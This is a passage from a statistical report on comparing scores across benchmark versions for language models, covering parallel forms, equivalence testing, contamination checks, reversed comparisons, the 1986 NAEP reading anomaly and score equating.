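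Researchers cannot test the definition of parallel forms directly, because true scores and error variances are unobservable. García-Pérez (2013) explains in *Statistical criteria for parallel tests* that they test its consequences instead. If the same group takes two parallel forms, the two sets of scores should have equal means and variances, and should correlate equally with any outside measure, such as another benchmark of the same skill.

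Unequal means suggest that the versions differ in easiness, and unequal variances suggest that they differ in slope or noise. If one version has a steeper slope and less noise, the variances can still be equal, but that version will usually correlate more highly with the outside measure.

The Bradley–Blackwood test checks in one step whether two versions have equal means and equal variances. It plots the difference between each test taker's two scores against their sum, then fits a straight line through all the points. For parallel versions, the line should be flat and lie at zero. If it slopes, the variances differ, because the covariance of the difference and the sum equals the difference between the variances. García-Pérez compared this test with two others in simulations and recommended it for its simplicity and slightly better performance.

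He considers parallelism established "beyond reasonable doubt" when such a test finds no significant difference. This is too generous, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% on one form and 50% on the other, with 100 questions on each. An ordinary test at the 5% level misses this ten-point difference about 70% of the time. With 2,400 questions per form, the same test detects a difference of only four points about 80% of the time, so forms can also fail because of a difference too small to matter.

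### Testing for equivalence

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the forms are alike. They choose a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test two hypotheses: that the first form is easier by at least the margin, and that it is harder by at least the margin. If they can reject both, they conclude that the forms are equivalent within that margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A small study gives a wide interval, so it tends not to establish equivalence.

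In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used this method on a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, the same software generates both versions with the same settings, and only the wording around the puzzle differs. Each language has 2,400 of these puzzles. The margin was 10 percentage points, the same tolerance that Choi and colleagues had used to set the difficulty levels.

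The study tested 15 models but left out three that scored below 3% overall, since a model that solves almost nothing will show almost no gap on any pair of forms. For the other 12, the English score minus the Korean score ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the largest gap, scoring 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so its 90% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 7.4. The interval is inside the margin but excludes zero, so the forms do differ for this model, but by an amount small enough to count as unimportant under that margin. With a five-point margin, both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, whose gap is 4.8 points, would fail.

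A margin of 10 points is too wide for ranking the best models, because the three frontier models in the study score between 75.8% and 83.4% in English, a range of less than eight points. The result therefore does not justify comparing one model's English score with another's Korean score.

The published scores also allow the older checks. Across the 12 models, the English and Korean means are 52.8% and 51.4%, the standard deviations are 22.6 and 22.1 points, and the scores correlate at 0.996. The difference in means is barely significant in a paired t-test, and there is no sign of a difference in slope.

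The Cipher puzzles in NOLLI show why matching difficulty on a single model isn't enough. The English version shifts letters, and the Korean version shifts the smaller units that make up a syllable. Choi and colleagues tuned each version separately for one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, which then scored 51.0% in English and 54.7% in Korean. GPT-5.5 also scores about the same on both, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 74.3% in English and 5.7% in Korean. Choi and colleagues never presented the versions as translations of each other. In follow-up experiments, they traced the difficulty of the Korean version to taking syllables apart and putting them back together, which many models do badly even when they can shift the units.

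Software generates the puzzles, so the makers can produce a new version whenever they need one. To check that new puzzles had the intended difficulty, they tested 50 in each of 24 combinations of task and difficulty. The reference model's accuracy was within the intended range in 20 combinations and at most seven percentage points outside it in the other four. With only 50 puzzles per combination, chance could explain those differences.

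### The public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. It has one public evaluation set and two hidden ones. In the first version of the benchmark, the public set turned out easier than the private one. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) aimed to make the second version's sets comparable.

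Chollet and colleagues wrote more puzzles than they needed and tested them on 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts. They then assigned puzzles to sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the sets.

This comes close to the recipe above, but the split wasn't random. New puzzles went preferentially to the hidden sets, and those already public stayed public. People also made only about seven attempts per grid. If attempts are independent and succeed 66% of the time, as they did on the final puzzles, the average for a 120-puzzle set has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true averages could differ by more than one point. Puzzles that are equally hard for people also need not be equally hard for AI systems, or have the same slope.

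The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, which is hidden and used to verify commercial models. With 120 puzzles in each set, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 points, so chance alone could explain the 3.2-point gap. Leaked puzzles or a small difference in difficulty could also explain it. The conditions differed too, since Land ran the public test himself and the semi-private run cost twice as much per puzzle.

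The public set in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is deliberately not matched to the private ones. It leaves out some of the mechanics in the private games, to make it harder for developers to tailor systems to them. A drop in score from the public to the private set is therefore expected and isn't evidence of memorisation.

### Three explanations for a lower score

When researchers write a new form to find out whether models have memorised the old one, a lower score can have other causes.

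| Cause | Expected pattern | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | All models lose points, except near the floor or ceiling | Give both forms to models older than the original test |
| Flatter slope | Strong models lose points relative to weak ones | Give both forms to unexposed models with a wide range of ability |
| Leaked questions | Exposed models lose more than unexposed models of equal ability | Match the models on a third test |

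In the best-known attempt, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, an imitation of the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the quality checks, and Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

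The creators of GSM1k checked in several ways whether its problems were like those in GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one problem more, so the new problems could still be somewhat harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B scored about the same on both. They suit this comparison because their training data predates GSM8K, but they solve so few problems of this type that their scores could hide a difference in difficulty.

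Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the frontier models of the time scored almost the same on both. Neither harder questions alone nor a flatter slope can explain why models with similar GSM8K scores dropped by very different amounts. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The drop also tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Leaked questions are therefore the best explanation for part of the drop. But Phi-2, which dropped 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it hadn't merely memorised answers.

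### Templates and larger numbers

Later researchers turned existing questions into templates. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 GSM8K problems and made 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. Nearly all of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, which the paper attributed to limits in logical reasoning.

Its significance test compared a model's 50 scores on the variants with its score on the originals, treating the original score as exact. But the originals are a single set of 100 questions, and their particular numbers may happen to suit a model. A fairer test would check whether the original score is unusual among the 50. The revised paper acknowledges a criticism of the test but says that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main argument.

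Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty and allowed for the small number of templates. Only eight models showed a significant change, even before a correction for testing 20 models. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four alternative prompts.

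They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although *GSM-Symbolic* had claimed otherwise. To separate the effect of larger numbers from that of memorisation, they controlled for the sum of the logarithms of all the numbers in each question. Half of the remaining cases were then no longer significant. Greater difficulty is therefore a plausible alternative to memorisation as an explanation here. The 12 models without a significant change may still have a drop that is too small to detect with 100 templates.

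The scoring rule can change the slope. *VAR-MATH* (2025) reports results on templated variants of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B scored 10.8% on the original 2024 questions. On the variants, it scored 3.2% when it had to solve every variant of a question to get credit, and 7.9% with partial credit. Most of the drop therefore comes from the all-or-nothing rule. If a model solves each variant 90% of the time, independently, it solves all five variants of a question 59% of the time. A model that solves each variant 70% of the time solves all five only 17% of the time, so the all-or-nothing rule widens the gap between the two models from 20 points to 42.

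The rule for scoring several wordings of the same question can reverse a ranking. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average score on reworded MMLU questions. LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when a model had to answer all five wordings correctly, but 9.3 points behind when one correct answer out of five was enough.

### Paraphrases

Models can score lower on paraphrased questions, even though paraphrasing keeps the numbers and the answer and so should preserve difficulty better than a template does. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword each question in six benchmarks five times, and tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the new wordings and one did better. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every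 benchmark.

Stable rankings suggest a cause that affects most models alike, such as clumsier wording. They don't rule out leaks, because all six benchmarks are old enough for most of the models to have been trained on them. More models lost points on the older benchmarks, as one would expect from leaks, but the correlation is weak and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on school science questions when the questions were paraphrased. Navarro Carranza did not check the training data for leaks, and he found that some paraphrases had added or lost information. If 5% of the paraphrases changed the correct answer, a model with 90% accuracy would lose up to 4.5 points even if it had memorised nothing.

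### How to recognise leaked questions

Comparing models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained afterwards mixes the effect of exposure with differences in ability, because the later models are usually also better. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that grouping models by training date failed to identify leaks. A stable effect appeared only for a benchmark whose release date fell in the middle of the models' training dates, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. Most benchmarks in its data had no unexposed models.

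The same problem occurs with questions, because easy ones are more likely to appear elsewhere online. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes estimating each question's difficulty from models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data. Researchers can then compare suspicious and unsuspicious questions of equal difficulty.

Comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions can fail to reveal a leak, even when the paraphrases are perfect. A model that has learned the solution to a leaked question may also solve a reworded version. If it does, the leak raises both scores and leaves little or no gap between them. *CleanScore* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately leaked some questions to a model and held others back as controls. In one experiment with GSM8K, the model newly solved 25 questions in their leaked wording, and its accuracy on fresh versions of those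 questions rose by 40 points. Selecting questions by their outcome inflates that number, so the paper's preferred measure compares the average gain on all leaked questions with the average gain on all controls.

Exposure doesn't guarantee a higher score either. In another of these experiments, the leak counted as successful only if it raised accuracy on the trained wording by at least five points more than on the controls. Instead, the change in accuracy was 22 points worse on the trained wording than on the controls.

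Hiding part of the question gives more direct evidence of a leak. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 41.2% of the questions in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, after seeing only the first 40% of the text. Skill at mathematics can't normally supply missing numbers, though some questions may be guessable from their opening. A result this high is therefore stronger evidence of a leak than a drop on a new form, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added to the ordinary score.

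## What does running the comparison in reverse reveal?

Matching two forms limits false gains in advance. If the forms already exist and don't match, a second comparison in the opposite direction can separate some of the causes of a false gain. Researchers can swap the order in which people take the forms, select extreme cases by their later scores instead of their earlier ones, or give the old model the new form and the new model the old form. People call all three reversals, but each addresses a different error.

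### Swapping the order of the forms

In 1974, the US Civil Service Commission introduced an examination for recent graduates, with separate parts for verbal ability, judgment, induction, deduction and number. Test takers also completed a sixth part that didn't count, which could be another form of one of the five. The Commission collected these answers to compare its forms. Wing (1980) reports in *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* that average scores were typically higher on the form people took second.

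If people score higher on the second form they take, either the first form was harder or taking it gave them useful practice. Having another group take the forms in reverse order separates these explanations. If form B is easier by *f* points and practice adds *p* points, people who take A first gain *p* + *f* on B, and people who take B first gain *p* − *f* on A. Half the sum of the two gains is the practice effect, and half the difference is the form effect. For example, if people gained 3 points when they took A first and 1 point when they took B first, practice would add 2 points and form B would be easier by 1.

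Wing compared both orders for two pairs of test forms, using results from 66,303 test takers. On induction, deduction and number, the form taken second always had the higher average, whichever form it was. The gain was a point or two on parts with 30 questions. That is about half to three quarters of the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in one person's score. Scores for verbal ability and judgment rose only slightly.

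The whole examination lasted three and a half hours, so these gains reflect practice, not greater ability. Some of the practice effect was better timing, since the gain on the number part shrank markedly when Wing left unanswered questions out of the calculation.

The two orders came from different test dates, so the groups may have differed a little. With only two forms in each comparison, the design also can't show whether A prepares people for B as well as B prepares them for A. And people may have tried less hard on the part that didn't count. For four of the five abilities they took that part first, so low effort on it would look like a practice effect. But judgment was one of those four and hardly improved, so low effort probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

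A language model can't practise in this way if its weights are fixed and it keeps no memory between runs. Its expected score on form B is the same whether it takes B first or last, so researchers don't need to swap the order. Order can still matter for agents that save notes from one task to the next, or for tests that put several questions into one prompt.

Developers can practise, however. *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter on evaluating treatments, warns that parallel forms don't prevent practice effects if people learn the format or a strategy. High reliability doesn't prevent them either, because everyone can improve while the ranking stays the same. In one example, children who had trained on a computer game improved on a language test, but so did an untrained group. A developer who trains the next model on a benchmark's format can produce a similar gain between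 model generations. That gain is part of *u*, and swapping the order of the forms won't remove it.

### Tracing extreme scores backwards

Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, give a hypothetical example in which a group of students takes a test twice. The mean is 10 both times, the spread doesn't change, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.50. Students who score 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, so they seem to have improved. But students who score 7 on the second test averaged 8.5 on the first, so they seem to have got worse.

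Regression toward the mean works in both directions because a correlation has no direction in time. The luck in an extreme score isn't expected to recur on the other test, whether that test came before or after. Campbell and Stanley also recommend comparing the spread of scores on the two tests. If the weak students had really improved and the strong ones really declined, the spread would have shrunk.

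Real change affects the forward and reverse comparisons differently. Suppose every student gains two points, so the mean rises from 10 to 12 and everything else stays the same.

| Students selected | Apparent change, no real gain | Apparent change, real gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points below the mean on the first test | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| 3 points below the mean on the second test | −1.5 | +0.5 |
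| Average of the two | 0 | +2 |

The average equals the real gain as long as both tests have the same spread and both groups are equally far from the mean. Someone who looked only at the first row would see a 3.5-point improvement and credit the teaching with nearly twice its actual effect.

This method is called *time-reversed analysis*. *Primer on Regression Artifacts* (Kenny, 1999), an outline of the book Kenny wrote with Campbell, lists it among the book's recurring themes. Kenny adds that someone whose score doesn't change may have changed the most once we account for regression. In Campbell and Stanley's data, a student who scores 13 on the first test is expected to score 11.5 on the second, so scoring 13 again is 1.5 points better than expected.

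Time-reversed analysis can't reveal which of two forms has the higher loading, because standardised scores shrink by the same factor in either direction, as the third section showed.

Selecting people on a third test can be more informative. Campbell and Stanley give the example of pupils who fail a classroom examination, take form A of a standard test, receive coaching and take form B about three months later. The examination probably correlates more highly with form A because the two are close in time. The pupils' scores will then be closer to the mean on form B even if the coaching had no effect. They call this apparent improvement a "pseudogain". If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.5, pupils who were 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on the examination will average 1.2 standard deviations below it on form A and 0.75 on form B, a pseudogain of 0.45.

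The higher correlation could also mean that form A has the higher loading. To find out, the school could select pupils by a second examination, held close to form B. If closeness in time was the reason, this examination would correlate more highly with B, and the pupils who failed it would seem to decline by 0.45. If form A has the higher loading, both examinations would correlate more highly with A, and both selections would show a gain. For benchmarks, one could similarly select models once by a leaderboard from the time of the old version and once by a leaderboard from the time of the new one.

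### Swapping the forms between two models

Suppose form A has a loading of 0.6 and form B has a loading of 0.9. An older model has an ability of 1.0 and a newer one has an ability of 1.2, in standard deviations above the mean of a fixed reference group. Their expected standardised scores are:

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Newer model | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Newer minus older | +0.12 | +0.18 |

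A leaderboard that has changed benchmark versions usually shows the older model's score on A and the newer model's score on B. This forward comparison gives a gain of 1.08 − 0.60 = 0.48, more than twice the true difference of 0.2. The reversed comparison, with the newer model on A and the older model on B, gives 0.72 − 0.90 = −0.18, so the better model appears worse.

The forward and reversed comparisons, 0.48 and −0.18, average 0.15. Dividing that by the mean loading of 0.75 gives 0.2, the true difference in ability. The form effect cancels in the average because it raises the forward comparison and lowers the reversed one by the same amount. Half the difference between the comparisons is 0.33, which is the form effect for a model midway in ability between the two models (0.3 × 1.1).

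The average is also the mean of the two same-form differences, +0.12 and +0.18, because both calculations add and subtract the same scores:

½[(*B*_new − *A*_old) + (*A*_new − *B*_old)] = ½[(*A*_new − *A*_old) + (*B*_new − *B*_old)]

If researchers have all four scores, they can compare the models on each form and skip the reversed comparison. The reversed comparison is still a good way to show readers how much of the advertised gain came from the form.

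In practice, we don't know the loadings exactly, so we can't use them to correct the average of 0.15, which has the right sign but understates the difference in ability. The two same-form differences give the ratio of the loadings, 0.18/0.12 = 1.5, but not their size. The ratio is reliable only if luck and *u* are small compared with the difference between the models.

The same calculation works in raw points for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. Astra's score on version 4.3 is 7.9 points below Sol's on version 4.1.1, while Astra's score on version 4.1.1 is 14.2 points above Sol's on version 4.3. The average is about three points in Astra's favour, halfway between its leads of 0.3 and 6 points on the two versions. Those leads are so far apart that the average is not very informative. They probably differ because the versions reward different skills.

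### What can still spoil the design

Companies withdraw old models, so researchers sometimes can't run them on a new form. This is partly why METR could re-score only some of its older models. If the older model's score on form B is missing, researchers can still compare the two models on form A. In the example, that comparison gives +0.12, but it may miss skills that only form B tests.

Leaked questions usually favour the newer model on the older form. If a leak raises the newer model's score on form A by 0.3, the reversed comparison changes from −0.18 to +0.12. The average doubles to 0.30, and the estimated difference in ability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. A much larger lead on the old form than on the new one is a warning sign of a leak, although a steeper slope on the old form could also cause it.

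A ceiling can make the average misleading. If the newer model leads by ten points on the new form but only one point on a nearly solved old form, the average lead of 5.5 points describes neither form well. A floor causes the same problem, as when the older model scores close to zero on the new form.

Two models' scores on the same form may not be comparable if the software changed between runs, for example if the older model took form A two years ago and the newer model takes it with today's software. Both models should take each form with the same software, grader and limits. The shared software can still suit one model better, as it did in METR's tests.

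### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students aged 9, 13 and 17. Its 1986 results suggested that reading scores had dropped steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's executive director called the drop "unbelievable". Other reading tests showed no similar decline, so officials postponed their report on trends and looked for a mistake. They also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, as a possible cause.

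In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in the assessment itself or estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. Students in 1984 had taken one version and those in 1986 another, so the year and the version had changed together.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that a panel of 15 experts also examined the results, and the majority blamed changes in design and administration. In 1986, testing took place 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984, and students had to answer more background questions. The panel suspected such changes had mainly affected weaker students, since the gap between low and high scorers was much wider in 1986. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. Stricter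 graduation requirements could have led more students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained.

Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the panel, disagreed. She argued that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching, such as the shift away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

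In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of students. Apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of results had to come from the tests and the way students took them. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' (1990) follow-up analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined only slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to Rothman's (1990) *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large drop in the 1986 results probably occurred because questions from the 1984 test appeared in a different context. Zwick's (1992) *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* attributed the drop "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions.

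These results slightly support Chall, since scores do seem to have declined a little. But scores recovered within two years, which is hard to explain by a lasting change in how schools taught reading. Zwick and colleagues cautioned that the results were not fully understood, and officials again left the 1986 scores out of the trend report.

The 1988 study was not a full crossed design, because the students of 1984 couldn't take the 1986 test. Using it to correct the 1986 results means assuming that the form effect was the same in both years. The study supports an explanation based on the order and context of questions, not on unequal loadings. Still, running the two tests side by side would have revealed a form effect from any cause, including one the researchers hadn't anticipated.

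Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended counting new questions towards long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. When NAEP updated its long-term assessment procedures in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel. The results were only a few points apart, according to Haertel's *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016).

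### Upgrading a grader and switching back

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested language models as graders of search results. The models rated how relevant a passage was to a query from 0 to 3, and Yu and colleagues compared these grades with human ones. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. With one set of instructions, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 raised exact agreement with the human grades from 23% to 36% on one collection of queries and from 24% to 41% on another.

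Despite this improvement, the upgrade lost some correct grades. Yu and colleagues report a loss of 6.7% for the upgrade and 21.8% for switching back, and they take the difference as a warning against using older models to save money.

The paper's text describes these percentages as shares of the grades that were correct before the switch, but they must be shares of all grades. The clearest evidence comes from another upgrade, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, which had a reported loss of 28.0%. GPT-4o Mini had at most 60% of the grades right, so losing 28% of those would lower agreement by at most 17 percentage points, yet agreement fell by at least 20 points on both collections. If the figure is a share of all grades, the upgrade lost nearly half of the previously correct ones.

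For Llama, the loss from switching back exceeds the loss from upgrading by 15.1 points, which lies between the improvements of 13 and 17 points on the two collections. This must be so, because the difference between the two losses is the difference in accuracy. The unequal losses therefore add no evidence that Llama 3.1 is the better grader. The 6.7% loss from upgrading is more informative, because it is more than a quarter of the grades that Llama 3 had right and the average scores don't show it.

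Starting with an older model's correct grades is also a form of selection, since those grades can only stay correct or become wrong. Two equally good graders with random errors would each appear to lose correct grades when compared with the other. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But overall agreement can stay the same while some grades become correct and others become wrong, so these repeats don't show how many correct grades an ordinary rerun would lose. For the open models, they assumed that identical runs give identical answers. If that is true, chance differences between runs can't explain the 6.7%.

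Changing the grading instructions can reverse the effect of a model upgrade. GPT-5 Mini agreed with the human grades much less often than GPT-4o Mini when it graded passages directly, but slightly more often when it used a fixed list of questions about each query. On the first collection, agreement fell from 56% to 36% with direct grading and rose from 39% to 45% with the list. The two changes average to a decline of seven percentage points, which neither set of instructions produced.

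### How precise is the four-score estimate?

When two models answer the same questions, most of the luck in the choice of questions affects both and cancels out. Only questions that one model solves and the other doesn't contribute to their difference. If the newer model alone solves a share *p* of the questions and the older model alone solves a share *q*, the difference in their scores is *p* − *q*. Its standard error, for *n* independent questions with one answer each, is

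*SE* = √[(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*]

The four-score estimate averages this difference over both forms. If the forms contain different, independently chosen questions, its standard error is

*SE*(average) = ½ √(*SE_A*² + *SE_B*²)

Suppose each form has 400 questions, of which the newer model alone solves 15% and the older model alone solves 10%. The newer model then leads by five points on each form, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Averaging the two forms leaves the lead at five points but reduces the standard error to 1.8. If the models still disagreed on 25% of questions, detecting a true lead of two points 80% of the time with this average would take about 2,450 questions per form.

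Ignoring the pairing makes the estimate look less precise than it is. If the models score 60% and 55%, treating all four scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the average instead of 1.8. An easy set of questions on form B raises the newer model's score in one comparison and the older model's score in the other, so most of its effect cancels out in the average.

With several runs per question, researchers can average each model's results on each question and take the difference between the models. The standard error for a form is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of *n*. If questions come in related groups, such as several about one document, the groups should count as the independent units. Dividing the estimate by a mean loading of 0.75 increases its standard error by a third, and uncertainty about the loadings increases it further.

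### Can a difference be reliable but false?

A standard error describes the precision of one difference. The *reliability of difference scores* describes how well the differences distinguish the models, for example when someone ranks models by how much they gained between two versions. It is the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the observed ones. If both forms have the same spread and the same reliability *ρ*, and their scores correlate at *r*, it is

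(*ρ* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Each form has a reliability of 0.84 and scores on the two forms correlate at 0.80, so the reliability of the differences is only 0.20. Most of the true variance is common to both forms, so subtraction removes it, while the random errors from both remain. A second run could therefore change the ranking by gain considerably, even though each form ranks the models quite consistently.

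The average gain can be well estimated even when the reliability of the differences is low. If every model gains exactly five points, the true differences don't vary, so their reliability is zero, but the five-point gain can still be measured precisely.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that textbooks make difference scores look less reliable than they are by assuming equal spreads and equal reliabilities. If two scores have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 and correlate at 0.70, their difference has a reliability of 0.50 when both standard deviations are 10, but 0.73 when the first is 5. Williams and Zimmerman therefore warn against standardising both sets of scores, which makes the spreads equal and lowers the estimate.

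Their argument suits teaching experiments, in which a successful course may really spread students further apart. But between benchmark versions, the spread can grow because the new form has a steeper slope. If the forms have slopes of 4 and 6 and the group's ability has a standard deviation of 2, the true difference between forms has a variance of 16 even when no model changes and *u* is zero. With an error variance of 16 on each form, the differences have a reliability of 0.33, which rises to 0.80 if repeated runs reduce each error variance to 2. The strongest models then show the largest gains, or the smallest losses, in almost every run, although none has improved.

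## How can scores from different versions be placed on one scale?

A good conversion between the scales of two forms would remove the false gains that unequal slopes produce. Psychometricians call any conversion between scales *linking*. They use *equating* only when the converted scores are interchangeable, so that nobody needs to know which form a score came from.

### The data a link needs

When different models take different versions of a benchmark, no formula can separate the difference between the models from the difference between the versions unless the two sets of results have something in common.

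Evaluators can place scores from two versions on one scale by giving both versions to the same models. They can also split a group of models at random and give each half one version, since the halves then differ in ability only by chance. If the two groups are neither the same models nor random halves of one group, the versions can share some questions, which testers call *anchor questions*.

Examination boards often use random groups because few people would sit two full tests. The ACT, an American college entrance test, did this for its mathematics forms (Kolen and Harris, 1988, *Comparison of Item Preequating and Random Groups Equating*). Test centres mixed two or three forms among the people in the room. In the first three rounds, between 2,438 and 3,753 people took each form.

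With 3,000 people per form, the difference in mean ability between two random groups has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations. With 20 models per form, the standard error is 0.32, large enough to hide most of the differences in this report. If the same 20 models take both forms and their scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the forms falls to 0.10. Running the same models on both forms is therefore the best choice for benchmarks, as long as the old models are still available.

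### Linear and equipercentile equating

Linear equating matches the means and standard deviations of the two forms. The first step is to standardise a score on form A. The second is to find the score on form B with the same standardised value:

*y* = *M_B* + (*S_B* / *S_A*)(*x* − *M_A*)

Here *x* is the score on form A, *y* is the converted score, *M* is a mean and *S* is a standard deviation. The second section's forms have slopes of 4 and 6, so in a group whose abilities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, true scores on those forms have standard deviations of 8 and 12. The formula then gives *y* = 1.5*x* − 35, the same relation between true scores as before, and converts the strongest model's 48 on form A to 37, its expected score on form B.

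Random error distorts this result. If the error has a standard deviation of 6 points on each form, the total standard deviations are 10 and 13.4. The multiplier then drops from 1.5 to 1.34, and the strongest model's score of 48 converts to 35.7 instead of 37.

A straight line also fails when one form has a ceiling. If the old form has a slope of 1 and the new form is two units harder, models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 score 73%, 88% and 95% on the old form, and 27%, 50% and 73% on the new one. A line through the first two models' scores converts the third model's 95% to 61%, 12 points below its actual 73%.

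*Equipercentile equating* lets the conversion curve. For each score on form A, we find the share of the group that scored at or below it, then find the score on form B that has the same share at or below it. The best model's 95% becomes 73%, because each is the top score on its form. The method needs enough test takers to estimate the whole curve, and Kolen and Harris smoothed the result to reduce the effect of chance.

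Linear equating, using the five models with scores on both versions of the Artificial Analysis index, converts GPT-6 Astra's 61.2 on the older version to 49 on the newer one. Equipercentile equating gives 50, because Astra ranked fourth of the five on the older version and 50 is the fourth-highest score on the newer one. Astra actually scored 53. Both conversions are based on how the group's scores changed, so they can't predict that the newer tasks would suit Astra.

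### Why matching spreads doesn't cure unequal loading

Linear equating gives both forms the same mean and standard deviation, as standardisation does, so the artefact from the second section remains. The unchanged model in that example still has an expected score of 0.6 on form A (loading 0.6) and 0.9 on form B (loading 0.9). Equipercentile equating doesn't remove the artefact either, because it gives the same conversion as linear equating when both sets of scores are normally distributed.

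Lord stated the missing condition, his *equity requirement*, in his 1980 book on item response theory. At every level of ability, the converted scores from one form must have the same distribution as the scores on the other. Test takers would then have no reason to prefer either form.

The two forms in the example fail this requirement badly. Suppose a regulator applies extra rules to every model that scores above 1 after equating. A model of average ability has an 11% chance of scoring above 1 on form A and a 1% chance on form B. For a model with an ability of 2, the chances are 60% on form A and 97% on form B. A developer who wanted to avoid the rules would choose form B for the average model and form A for the stronger one.

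Lord showed that, in practice, two test forms with measurement error can meet the requirement only if they are strictly parallel, in which case they need no equating. Conversions between real benchmark versions are therefore approximations, and what matters is how large the remaining errors are.

### Dividing by the loading

If we know the loadings, we can remove the error in the average by dividing each standardised score by the loading of its form.

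| A model with an ability of 1 | Form A (loading 0.6) | Form B (loading 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected standardised score | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Spread around it | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Expected score after dividing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spread after dividing | 1.33 | 0.48 |

The pseudogain disappears on average, but the division increases the noise along with the score. A single result on form A is still much less informative than one on form B, and the forms still fail the equity requirement because their scores have different spreads.

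Dividing by the loading is risky for a model picked for its high score. A score of 2 on form A becomes 3.33, but models that score 2 have an average ability of 1.2 (see the third section). The corrected score is right on average for a model of known ability, but to estimate an unknown ability from one score, we have to multiply by the loading.

Two forms are not enough to estimate the loadings. If they share nothing but the ability, their scores correlate at the product of the loadings, here 0.54, and many pairs of loadings have that product. A third form of the same kind solves this problem:

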